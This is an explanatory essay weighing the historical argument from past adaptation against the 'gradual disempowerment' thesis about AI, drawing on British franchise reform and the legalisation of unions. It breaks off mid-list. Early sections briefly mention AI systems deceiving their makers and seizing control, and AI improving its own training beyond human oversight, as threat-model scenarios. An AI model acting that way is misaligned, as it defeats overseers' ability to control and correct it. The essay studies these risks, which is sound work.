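# Past Adaptation to Disruptive Technology as a Reason for Optimism about AI

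## What is the argument from past adaptation, and what does it answer?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover. People who doubt that this will happen often argue that societies have already absorbed the printing press, the steam engine, the railroad and the radio. These inventions wrecked livelihoods and frightened people, yet many of the countries that went through these changes ended up with richer populations and more democratic governments. The doubters expect societies to adapt to AI as well.

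The argument from past adaptation should be judged as a reply to the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which is narrower and odder than the general fear that AI will make life worse.

### A society that stops needing people

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve an abrupt event, such as an AI system deceiving its makers and then seizing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe that requires neither a plot by AI systems nor a sudden jump in their capabilities.

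Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve human wants fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people to run, which limits how badly rulers and employers can treat them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. Companies need workers to make things and customers with wages to buy them. In the United States, household spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. They suspect that this dependence protects people more than voting does, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

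Suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than people at nearly every job. Firms that keep their human staff lose business to firms that don't. Wages shrink as a share of income, so the government comes to depend on taxing AI companies' profits instead of wages. It then has less to lose by neglecting schools or ignoring voters. Automated surveillance and weapons also reduce its need for willing police and soldiers. Nobody has to intend this result for it to happen, and AI companies can make it harder to legislate against by spending part of their growing profits on lobbying and publicity.

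Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy, would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's co-authors, said in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people in that situation might become "full-time activists", since pressing the government for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead.

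Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to secure even food, land and energy, from "relative disempowerment", in which they may grow richer than ever but lose their say over what the economy makes and what the state does. Relative disempowerment is harder to argue about because it would look like success by the usual economic measures.

This argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it because no country has yet stopped needing its people. The closest example is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue, depends little on taxing its people, and can therefore be less responsive to them. The idea has still spread well beyond specialists. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* cites a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

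### The reply, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues themselves raise the historical objection that technological disruption has usually left people better off. The full objection is as follows.

1. Earlier technologies were also disruptive. They destroyed trades, uprooted people and concentrated wealth.
2. Institutions adapted. People made or remade laws, agencies, organisations and customs in response.
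3. Popular power, meaning the ability of ordinary people to influence the decisions that govern them by voting, bargaining, protest or refusal to cooperate, survived or grew.
4. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that mattered.
5. So institutions will probably adapt to AI, and popular power will probably survive it.

The step to the conclusion is inductive, so all four premises could be true and the conclusion still false. It also depends heavily on the phrase "the respects that mattered", and nobody can say which respects those are without a view of why adaptation worked before.

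Few people write out all five lines of the argument. Schlott (2026) calls history "a helpful guide" in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. The headline continues, "But History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". The claim that technology makes lives better is different from premise 3, though a hurried reader might confuse the two.

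The substitution is easier to see where an author supplies figures, as Kapanadze (2026) does in *Robotize this*, a reply to a book by Igor Lipsitz that predicts a catastrophe in the labour market. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, and the people who left it found work in factories and services. The shipping container cut the cost of loading a tonne of cargo from $5.86 to $0.16, which nearly eliminated dockers' jobs but greatly expanded world trade. Output per person worldwide has grown about fifteenfold since 1820. These facts are good evidence against a forecast of permanent mass unemployment, but nearly all of them concern what people earn, buy and do with their time. Kapanadze does mention paid holidays, sick leave, pensions and the ban on child labour, but writes only that such benefits "appeared". The argument about power concerns how some people demanded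 these benefits and others conceded them. Kapanadze also blames inefficient institutions, not technology, for the uneven spread of the gains, which makes the good outcome depend on the institutions whose future is in doubt.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) comes closer to making the full argument. It says that market economies have "repeatedly demonstrated a remarkable capacity for adaptation" and that AI seems to be following the same pattern. Again, the gains it describes are productivity, wealth and welfare, and it doesn't mention popular power.

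Premise 4 can also support worries about AI, because anyone who relies on AI's resemblance to past technologies has to accept the bad parts of the record along with the good. A May commentary in The Washington Times (2026), for example, granted the worry about AI and inequality, saying that progress has always brought such disparities and that there is no reason to expect anything else this time.

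More careful authors treat AI's resemblance to past technologies as an open question. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) presents continuity as one hypothesis ("Institutions, though often slow, eventually adapt") and rupture as another, then proposes tests to distinguish them. For example, evidence that AI systems materially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight would count in favour of rupture. A premise that specific evidence could disprove is more useful than an appeal to history in general.

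Some evidence suggests that premise 4 is the main point of disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and compared optimists with pessimists. On employment, they found 66 optimistic conclusions, 36 pessimistic and 18 neutral. They looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two sides settled everything else. Forecasts made up 48% of these roots but only 19% of all premises, while claims about present or past fact made up under 8% of the roots and 34% of the premises. The optimists argued that new jobs have offset lost ones before. Some of the pessimists accepted this but denied that the precedent applies to AI, because AI extends to thinking itself. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and they were discussing jobs, not power. But the pattern fits the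 wider debate, in which both sides mostly accept the history and disagree about whether it applies to AI.

The best scholarly version of the optimists' case relies on how people and states respond to disruption, and hardly mentions prosperity. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a paper from the Czech Academy of Sciences, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and that ordinary people appear in their scenario as onlookers. But people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812 and farm labourers broke threshing machines in 1830–1834. In 2023, American screenwriters bargained and struck over the use of AI. States also differ, so the European Union, China and the United States are unlikely to change at the same speed or in the same direction.

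This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline, but it may not support premise 5, as Jedlička acknowledges. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a government that suppresses an uprising may come out stronger. He writes that societies have often corrected themselves, but he warns against survivorship bias, which means judging from the cases that came through while overlooking those that did not. He finds no assurance that societies will be as lucky with AI. His argument suggests that people will probably fight back, but they could lose.

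Kulveit and colleagues can accept premise 3 and explain it. Wiblin, summarising the 80,000 Hours interview, says that for most of history ordinary people had almost no control over their governments, and that liberal democracy arrived at about the time of the Industrial Revolution, probably not by coincidence. If industrial states shared power because they had come to need educated workers, taxpayers and conscripts, then the growth of popular power is evidence of what happens when a technology makes people more useful. It would offer little comfort about a technology that makes them less useful. An optimist could instead attribute the same events to a general capacity of societies to correct themselves, an explanation that agrees with the first about much of the nineteenth century but leads to a different conclusion about AI.

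### Possible or probable

People draw two conclusions from past adaptation. The weaker is that institutions can adapt to AI, and the stronger is that they probably will, without special effort.

One clear success is enough to establish the weak conclusion, and history has more than one. That conclusion refutes only fatalism, and it settles very little because hardly anyone in this dispute rejects it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves believe intervention is still possible, although they add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

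The strong conclusion needs much more. The successes have to be a fair sample of what happened, and whatever caused them has to be still at work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, concede that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators, and conclude that "improvement is possible", which leaves open whether the safeguards will be good enough in any given case. They write the difficulty as a gap that changes over time:

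G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the AI capabilities that matter, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, limit and interrupt them. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap widens even if institutions improve every year. Even if C_control keeps pace, the safeguards may have been inadequate from the start. Nobody has units to measure either quantity, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, so the formula only helps organise the question. It does show why institutions may prove inadequate even if they have always improved.

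The words "without special effort" raise another problem for the optimist. Much of what is called adaptation did take special effort: people organised, struck, petitioned and sometimes went to prison. If that holds generally, history supports at most an intermediate conclusion, that institutions will probably adapt if people push about as hard as they did before and if pushing still works. That is a respectable form of optimism, but it doesn't justify making less effort.

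### Three ways to count success

Whether a society "came through" a technology depends on what one counts, and three standards give different answers.

Living standards are people's real wages, hours of work, health, length of life, and security in sickness and old age. Formal rights are what the law allows people to do, such as vote, form a union, strike, publish or sue. Actual influence is whether the wishes of ordinary people change what governments and employers decide. It is by far the hardest of the three to measure. The best evidence is a decision that went differently because people voted, struck or refused to cooperate, when those in power would have lost something by imposing what they wanted anyway. A group's leverage is what it can make rulers or employers lose by withholding work, taxes, military service or obedience.

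People can grow richer and keep all their legal rights, yet lose the power to stop their government from doing something most of them oppose. In Norvia, an invented small port state, dockers and office workers earn most of the income and pay most of the taxes. When the government plans to clear a lakeside district for a power station, the dockers stop work, the harbour closes, and the cabinet drops the plan within a week. Thirty years later, AI systems run the port and the offices. Four companies pay nearly all the tax, and every household receives a payment worth twice the old average wage. Citizens have kept all their rights, and elections still take place every four years under the same law. The government again plans to clear the district, this time for a data centre. Three quarters of voters object and a hundred thousand of them march, but the port keeps running and the government loses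 no revenue. Both main parties need the four companies' taxes to fund the household payment, so neither opposes the plan, and the clearance begins on schedule.

In history, too, having rights has not always meant having influence. Duvenaud's example, as Wiblin summarises it, is monarchy, where kings once held absolute power but ended as figureheads, still on the throne with very little room to manoeuvre. People can also have influence without a vote if a ruler fears a riot or a mutiny.

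Each standard also needs a date at which to apply it. Some writers regard AI as a normal technology, and expect it to spread and become subject to rules as earlier inventions did. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* accepts the comparison for the sake of argument and considers the people who lived through earlier changes. It estimates that farming brought more food but then some ten thousand years of worse health, and that the bad phase of industrialisation lasted closer to a century. Those durations are rough, and the essay acknowledges that so few cases make a poor base rate. It also names exceptions, such as vaccines and modern sanitation, which helped people almost at once. Still, judging industrial Britain by the living standards of 1840 will give a different result from judging it by those of 1940, and an optimist who cites only the later date has left out two or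 three generations.

Two recurring objections to the whole comparison challenge premise 4. The speed objection is that AI may spread through offices, factories and ministries faster than legislatures, courts and unions can respond. The causes of past success would still operate, but would have too little time. The generality objection is that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people other work to move into, whereas AI may come to do nearly all of it. In that case, some of the causes of past success may disappear, and extra time would not bring them back.

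## How did industrial societies come to give most adults the vote?

The spread of the vote is the best evidence for premise 3, that popular power survived or grew as technology changed. In 1830 Britain had steam-driven cotton mills and a new railway between Liverpool and Manchester, but very few of its people could vote. By 1928 nearly every adult could. The men who held the vote in 1830 had good reason not to share it, and whether their decision to extend it is a reason for optimism about AI depends on why they made it.

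Britain widened the franchise, meaning the right to vote and the set of people who hold it, in five steps.

| Year | Electorate afterwards | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | 813,000 | Mostly middle-class men with property |
| 1867 | 2.52 million, up from 1.4 million | Many working men in towns |
| 1884 | About double | Many working men in the countryside, including farm labourers |
| 1918 | About 21 million, up from under 8 million | Nearly all remaining men over 21, and women over 30 who met a property test |
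| 1928 | Nearly 29 million | Women, on the same terms as men |

The nineteenth-century figures come from *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), an influential account of these reforms. The 1832 Act left some 23 million people without a vote. It also left 123 constituencies with fewer than 1,000 voters each, where a rich patron could often settle the result. Until the Ballot Act of 1872, people voted in public, in front of their landlords and employers, so many British voters couldn't choose freely.

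France moved faster but less steadily. After the revolution of 1830, property rules limited the electorate to about 0.75% of the population. The revolution of 1848 gave all men the vote, but Louis Napoleon, the elected president, seized power in 1851. A lasting republic came only after Prussia defeated France in 1870.

In the German Empire, founded in 1871, all men over 25 could vote, but the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled voting in the countryside. German men had broader voting rights than British men but much less influence over government until military collapse and revolution produced the Weimar Republic in 1918–1919. Sweden gave all men a vote for one chamber of parliament in 1909 and conceded full democracy in 1918, while revolutions were under way in Russia and Germany.

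### Why the rich could not simply promise money

Property owners knew that extending the vote put their wealth at risk. Lord Elcho, a leading opponent of reform in the 1860s, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". Fear of revolution may explain why men like him lost the argument, but it doesn't explain why elites conceded votes rather than money, which they could have stopped handing out once the unrest ended.

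Acemoglu and Robinson, economists who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, argue that the poor turn down the money because the elite has a commitment problem. The elite will later have reason to break its promise, so nobody believes it.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In most periods the poor are too disorganised to threaten the elite. Occasionally a slump or a lost war gives them a chance to overthrow the government and take over the country's capital stock, though the fighting would destroy much of it. In such a crisis, the elite moves first. It can do nothing, tax itself for that period and share out the proceeds, or extend the franchise, which lets the poor majority permanently set the tax rate. The poor then decide whether to revolt. The model assumes that a revolt in a crisis always succeeds and that nobody can take the vote back.

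Suppose 80% of people are poor and own 1 unit of capital each (including land, tools and skills), while the other 20% are rich and own 16 each. The average is 4. A unit of capital earns 1 per period in the open market, or 0.8 in informal work that the government can't tax. The highest workable tax is 20%, because above that rate everyone would switch to informal work. People value next period's income at 0.9 of today's, so an income of 1 per period forever is worth 10.

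With no concession, a poor person earns 1 per period. In a revolution, 30% of the capital survives, or 1.2 per head of the population, and the poor divide it among themselves, getting 1.5 each. In a democracy, the poor vote for the 20% tax and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. A poor person keeps 0.8 and receives 0.8, for a total of 1.6.

| Outcome | Poor person, per period | Poor person, total value | Rich person, total value |
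|---|---|---|---|
| No concession | 1 | 10 | 160 |
| Revolution | 1.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Democracy | 1.6 | 16 | 136 |

Democracy costs each rich person 24, which is much better than losing everything. Paying the poor only during crises would be cheaper still. The most the elite can offer in a crisis is the same 1.6 that democracy would provide, but in quiet periods the poor go back to earning 1. If q is the share of periods in which the threat arises, the offer is worth

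V(q) = 16 − 5.4 × (1 − q)

to a poor person. The 5.4 is the value today of an extra 0.6 in every future period, all of which the poor lose if the threat never returns. In that case the offer is worth only 10.6. If the threat returns half the time it is worth 13.3, still less than the 15 from revolution. It reaches 15 only when the threat arises in about 81% of periods. Below that level money can't buy peace and the vote can, because voters go on collecting the 0.6 in quiet years.

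Oddly, the model implies that the best-organised workers may not win the vote at all. If the threat of revolution arises in 90% of periods, the elite can prevent it with a tax of about 18% during crises. Each rich person then ends up with 140, compared with 136 under democracy. Workers who can threaten the government nearly every year can enforce the promise of money themselves, while those who can do so only once in a generation need the vote written into law to secure future payments. Acemoglu and Robinson see this pattern in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Its rulers offered workers social insurance but no control of the government, while Britain and France extended the vote to workers who were less organised.

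The proposition behind this result later had to be corrected. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on Acemoglu and Robinson's own *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). Poor people who expect to get the vote at the next crisis have a reason to take the money now and wait. In the example, waiting is better for them than revolution once the threat of revolution arises in more than about 31% of periods. The elite can then put off reform, but if it always does so, the poor stop waiting. When the threat arises in between 31% and 81% of periods, neither side has a single best policy, so both must act unpredictably, and sometimes the result is a revolution. The vote is certain only below 31%. A frequent threat still makes the vote less likely, but reform is now uncertain in many of the cases where it had seemed guaranteed.

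Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argues that sharing power usually makes the opposition better able to overthrow the ruler later, and that the opposition can't credibly promise not to use that strength. A ruler may therefore prefer to fight now, while still strong. If Paine is right, some of the countries that reformed peacefully could easily have had civil wars instead.

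The model is also a bad fit for Britain's first reform, in 1832. Acemoglu and Robinson note that giving the vote to only part of the population has no value as a commitment unless the poor become the majority of voters, and in 1832 they were still far from a majority. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest a version with a middle class that might explain the sequence of reforms, but the simple version with only rich and poor fits only the reforms from 1867 onward.

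### Was the threat real, and did it work?

Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, prime minister in 1831, as saying "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misread him. Grey did tell the House of Lords in November 1831 that no one opposed universal suffrage more firmly than he did, and that he wanted to "put an end to such hopes and projects". He may have been conceding some reform to prevent revolution, but he could equally have been reassuring hostile peers, and no single speech can settle which.

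The contrast between the 1850s and 1867 is more persuasive. Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to give votes to better-off workers, but failed. The historian Stephen Lee, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, writes that the Commons "saw no need for it". Britain then went through a sharp slump, the Reform League was founded, and riots broke out in Hyde Park in July 1866. Parliament passed a more radical bill the next year.

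Examples are easy to find, though, and riots and reforms may share a cause, so several researchers have looked for evidence that avoids these problems. Toke Aidt and Raphael Franck studied the Swing riots, in which farm labourers broke threshing machines across rural England in 1830. They compared the general election held shortly before the riots with the one in 1831 to test whether constituencies with riots nearby became more likely to elect a supporter of reform. Since local discontent might have caused both the riots and the votes, they used the fact that rioting spread by word of mouth along the roads, so some places had riots largely because of where they lay on the road network. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, reports that the estimates imply the two reform-friendly parties would not have won their majority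 in 1831 without the riots.

The machine-breakers may therefore have had a large indirect impact, though Jedlička calls their direct impact short-lived. They gained little themselves. The old electorate voted in 1831, the men who gained the vote in 1832 were mostly middle-class, and farm labourers did not get it until 1884.

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied what happened to voting rights in European countries from 1820 to 1938 when a revolution broke out elsewhere. The king of Denmark could judge his own risk of revolution from a rising in Vienna, and Danish politics was unlikely to have caused that rising. One additional revolutionary event abroad was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and a 75% rise in the odds of a major suffrage reform. A rise of that size in the odds would take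 a country's chance of reform from 5% to a little over 8%.

Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, urbanisation, education, war and inequality, among other things. An unmeasured factor could still explain the effect, but they calculate that it would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as everything they measured. The effect was also stronger between countries that were near each other or had similar languages, as one would expect if it spread through news. Aidt and Leon found something similar in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, where riots that followed droughts raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points.

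These results show that threats lead to reform, but not that the commitment problem is the reason, because a nervous government might concede votes for another reason. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) tested the model's odd implication directly. In 1864 the Russian government set up local assemblies that could levy taxes and pay for schools and health care, and it fixed in advance how many seats peasants would get in each of 365 districts. Peasants got fewer seats where unrest had been more frequent between 1851 and 1863, as the model predicts, while most other theories predict the opposite.

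The same study also tested the model's mechanism. If seats substitute for the threat of revolt, the link between unrest and spending on the poor should be closest in districts with no assembly. Castañeda Dower and colleagues used the growth in rural schools from 1860 to 1880 as their measure of spending and found the reverse. The model's prediction about seats held, but its mechanism did not. Officials may simply have disliked giving seats to troublemakers, which would produce the same pattern without a commitment problem.

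The economist Roger Congleton doubts that threats explain much about these reforms. Aidt and colleagues quote his objection that governments nearly always passed them under existing constitutional rules, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing visible. The Chartists, who campaigned in Britain for votes for all men in the 1830s and 1840s, are one example. Treisman (2020) goes further in *Democracy by Mistake*. He reviews democratisations since 1800 and concludes that those in power chose democracy deliberately, for whatever motive, in at most about a third of cases. In about two thirds, democracy came because rulers made mistakes while trying to prevent it. This should trouble optimists about AI, because they cannot rely on powerful people making similar mistakes.

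### Other reasons to share power

Elites may have extended the vote because they came to think that excluding most people was unfair. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that Rousseau and Paine had readers all over Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Sweden and Germany democratised decades after France and Britain. That is a good argument against the view that ideas triggered reform, but ideas may still explain why angry crowds asked for votes rather than only bread.

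The threat of revolution explains, at best, how men got the vote. Changed values are a more plausible explanation for women's suffrage than for men's. British campaigners cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, and their leader Emmeline Pankhurst held that "Parliament never grants reform unless it is terrorised". Acemoglu and Robinson judge that this was not a serious threat of revolution. They attribute the reforms of 1918 and 1928 mostly to changed attitudes, and add that votes for women threatened property less, since women were not poorer as a class. Women's work during the First World War probably helped to change those attitudes. Even so, in 1918 Parliament set the minimum voting age for women at 30, which kept them a minority of voters for another ten years. German and Swedish women got the vote as part of the general settlement after the war, and French women first voted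 in 1945, almost a century after French men.

Party rivalry may also explain why the vote was extended, and Britain's Reform Act of 1867 is the best example. The Liberals proposed a moderate reform in 1866, and Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives helped to defeat it. Disraeli then took office and passed a bolder one, apparently hoping that grateful new voters would support him. If so, he miscalculated. His Act increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns, where his party was weak, but by only 45% in the counties, where it was strong, and he lost the 1868 election. Acemoglu and Robinson think that both parties had come to see reform as unavoidable and were competing to set its terms. If they are right, outside pressure explains why an Act was passed, and party rivalry explains its details.

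Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offer a different account of the conflict inside the elite. In their theory, politicians win over a small electorate by handing out favours, but as the electorate grows, favours become expensive and politicians do better by promising things that everyone uses, such as drains and clean water. Members of the elite who are tired of paying for other people's favours may therefore want a larger electorate, even when people without the vote pose no threat. The theory is somewhat plausible for Victorian Britain, where growing industrial towns badly needed drains. It is less helpful for Germany in 1918, where army units were in revolt.

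A related idea is that the middle classes, who held power only some of the time, gave workers the vote to gain allies against the rich. In Sweden, the Liberals did join the Social Democrats to force reform through. But in Britain, Acemoglu and Robinson find that few middle-class politicians in the 1860s wanted workers to vote, because the middle classes expected to pay for it.

Rulers may also have traded votes for soldiers, as Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni propose. A state that needs millions of willing conscripts has a reason to listen to them. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and concluded that railroads made it possible to move and supply huge armies in the nineteenth century, and that accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late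 twentieth.

The idea that mass armies led to a wider vote fits Britain in 1918 rather well, since many returning soldiers had failed the old residence and property tests and Parliament could hardly keep excluding them. Aidt and Jensen also find some evidence that war triggered reform. But Britain had no conscription until 1916, so mass armies can't explain the reforms of 1832, 1867 or 1884, and Sweden democratised in 1918 after staying out of the First World War.

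The right to vote outlasted the need for conscripts, which may have helped produce it, and this supports the optimists' case. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended the draft in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from anyone as a result. However, both governments still depended on their citizens as workers and taxpayers, so this was a fairly weak test.

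### What the vote changed, and how people lost it

Governments behaved differently once more people could vote. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson also cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all the income). It rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901.

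The timing fits their theory. However, they admit that the inequality data are poor, and the later tax figure includes the cost of a world war. Of the three, schooling is the best evidence of influence, because Parliament committed itself to schools for all in 1870, three years after urban workers got the vote. Even so, employers who wanted literate workers had their own reasons to support it.

Governments can take the vote back, although the model treats it as permanent on the grounds that people are harder to exclude once they have formed parties. In June 1848, four months after the revolution that won French men the vote, the army crushed a workers' rising in Paris. In 1850 a conservative assembly took the vote away from 2.8 million men. The commitment problem would lead us to expect this if a law can be repealed, because the reason to keep the promise had passed with the threat. Paine's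 extension of the model suggests that a share of power lasts better when it also gives people the means to defend it, which the French workers had lost in June 1848.

The reversal in the American South was larger and lasted much longer. After the Civil War, federal law and troops secured the vote for Black men there, and from 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment forbade states to deny it because of race. The federal government stopped using troops to protect that right in 1877. From 1890 onwards, southern states introduced poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules that never mentioned race, and white violence kept many more Black southerners from voting. The historian C. Vann Woodward reports in *The Strange Career of Jim Crow* that Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. Most Black southerners could not vote freely again until after the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

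The amendment stayed in the Constitution throughout this period, and landowners still relied on Black southerners to grow cotton. This counts against the view that people keep power as long as the economy needs them. But sharecroppers had little leverage because they could hardly withhold their work when they were in debt to their landlords and faced hostile courts and the risk of lynching.

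## How did trade unions go from crime to legal right?

Unlike sharecroppers in the American South, a few hundred miners or mill hands could stop a pit or a factory in a morning, but for much of the nineteenth century they risked prison by doing so. Trade unions use the threat to stop work in collective bargaining, in which workers negotiate pay and conditions with an employer as a group. Lawmakers and judges in Britain and the United States took more than a century to accept collective bargaining.

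| What changed in law | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Workers no longer faced prosecution for organising | Partly in 1824–1825, more fully in 1871–1875 | 1842 in Massachusetts, later elsewhere |
| Employers could no longer use the civil courts to break most strikes | 1906 | 1932 |
| Employers had to bargain with a union their workers had chosen | No lasting rule until 1999 | 1935 |

Each change gave unions only partial protection. Workers who can't be jailed for striking can still lose their union's savings in a lawsuit, and employers can still refuse to meet a union that is safe from lawsuits.

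### Britain, 1799 to 1834

Parliament passed the Combination Act of 1799 during the war with revolutionary France, when ministers suspected workers' clubs of plotting a revolution at home. The Act let a single magistrate jail a worker for up to three months for joining with others to seek higher pay or shorter hours. A revised Act in 1800 required two magistrates and also banned employers from combining, though employers were almost never prosecuted.

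With unions illegal, some workers bargained by wrecking machines. The Luddites began smashing knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Many of them had worked with such machines all their lives. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings at reduced pay, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid the agreed rates. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent some 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. After trials before a special court at York, 17 men were hanged in January 1813, three for murdering a mill owner and the others for attacks and robberies.

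Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, more because of clever lobbying than unrest. Francis Place, a London tailor who had once led a strike, and Joseph Hume, a radical member of Parliament, argued that banning unions provoked workers to form them and that unions would fade away if they were legal. Instead a wave of strikes followed, and in 1825 Parliament withdrew much of the new freedom. Workers could still combine, but only over wages and hours, and vague offences such as "molesting" and "obstructing" covered much of what strikers do.

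This did little to protect six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset in 1834. They had legally formed a union after their wages fell. But new members had sworn a secret oath, so prosecutors used a law that Parliament had passed in 1797 after mutinies in the navy. The judge sentenced all six to seven years' transportation to Australia. The government pardoned them in 1836 after large protests.

### Prison for leaving a job

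Even a worker who had never joined a union could go to prison for walking out. Under Master and Servant law, breaking an employment contract was a crime for a worker but only a civil matter for an employer. In 1860 courts convicted about 7,000 workers under this law. The courts sent 1,699 to a house of correction, fined 1,971, and ordered one whipped. Nearly all the rest lost wages or paid costs.

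These penalties had medieval origins, but Parliament adapted them to industry in a way that favoured employers. Naidu and Yuchtman explain in the web appendix to their study that the early labour laws applied most clearly to farm workers, and that Parliament extended criminal enforcement as new industries grew.

*Coercive Contract Enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2013) examines when employers used this power. It looks at changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal, which raised or lowered demand for labour in the districts that produced them. When prices rose, rival firms offered better pay, so workers had more reason to leave. Prosecutions rose too, which suggests that employers were using magistrates to keep workers who could have earned more elsewhere. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalty in 1875, wages in counties that had seen more prosecutions rose more and responded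 more strongly to changes in labour demand.

The last finding suggests that the change in the law may not have helped every worker. In Naidu and Yuchtman's model, a worker would like a steady wage in good times and bad, but can't credibly promise to stay when other firms are paying more. The threat of prison made that promise believable. Some workers may therefore have given up higher wages in a boom in return for protection in a slump, and lost that protection when the law changed.

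The evidence is only moderately strong. *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"* (Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the original tables and then varied the method. The results held in half of the checks, and the test statistics averaged 74% of their original size. The findings were sensitive to a comparison with prosecutions for other offences, which matters because a boom might increase the courts' work in general.

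### How British unions won immunity

Parliament legalised unions more fully after the Reform Act of 1867 gave many of their members the vote. The Trade Union Act of 1871 ended the rule that a union was unlawful simply because it restrained trade, and it let unions protect their funds in court. However, another Act passed the same day made most picketing a crime.

Unions campaigned against the picketing law, and Disraeli's government repealed it in 1875. Under the new rules, strikers were no longer guilty of criminal conspiracy for doing together what was not a crime for one person to do alone. The Employers and Workmen Act of the same year made breach of contract mainly a civil matter for both employers and workers.

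Employers turned to lawsuits. In 1901 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the Taff Vale Railway Company in South Wales could sue the union itself for losses from a strike the year before. The union had to pay about £42,000 in damages and legal costs, and any large strike could now bankrupt the union that called it. Many unions that had seen little need for a party of their own changed their minds. The union-backed Labour Representation Committee more than doubled its affiliated membership in about two years and won 29 seats in the 1906 election. That year the new Liberal government passed the Trade Disputes Act, which protected unions from such claims.

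The Act didn't require employers to negotiate. British unions still had to make it expensive for employers to refuse, and many could. British union membership grew from about 2 million in 1900 to 4 million in 1914.

### The American route through the courts

American prosecutors treated early unions as criminal conspiracies. In 1806 a Philadelphia jury convicted eight shoemakers who had jointly refused to work below a set rate. The turning point was *Commonwealth v. Hunt* in 1842, a case about Boston bootmakers who refused to work alongside a non-member. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts ruled that workers could legally organize unless their aims or methods were criminal. The ruling was binding only in Massachusetts, but judges in other states gradually followed it.

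Employers then turned to a quicker method, the injunction, which is a judge's order to stop doing something. A judge could issue one within hours, often without hearing from the union, and could jail anyone who disobeyed it without a jury trial. In 1894 the American Railway Union boycotted trains that carried Pullman sleeping cars, in support of strikers at the Pullman works near Chicago. A federal court barred the union's leaders from even persuading people to join in. President Grover Cleveland sent troops, the strike collapsed, and the union's president, Eugene Debs, got six months in jail for contempt of court. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence in 1895. The legal historian William Forbath estimates that American courts issued at least 4,300 labour injunctions between 1880 and 1930.

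The Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 barred federal judges from issuing injunctions against most peaceful strikes. It also stopped federal courts from enforcing "yellow-dog" contracts, in which a worker promised not to join a union. Employers could still sack union members and refuse to negotiate.

The Wagner Act of 1935 addressed both problems. If workers at a steel mill want a union, they can ask the National Labor Relations Board, which the Act created, to hold a vote. The Board decides which jobs the union would represent, for example all production jobs but no managers, and runs a secret ballot. If most of the votes favour the union, it bargains for everyone in those jobs, including people who voted against it. The company has to negotiate seriously over pay, hours and conditions, but it doesn't have to agree to anything.

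Employers also may not commit any of five "unfair labor practices". They may not:

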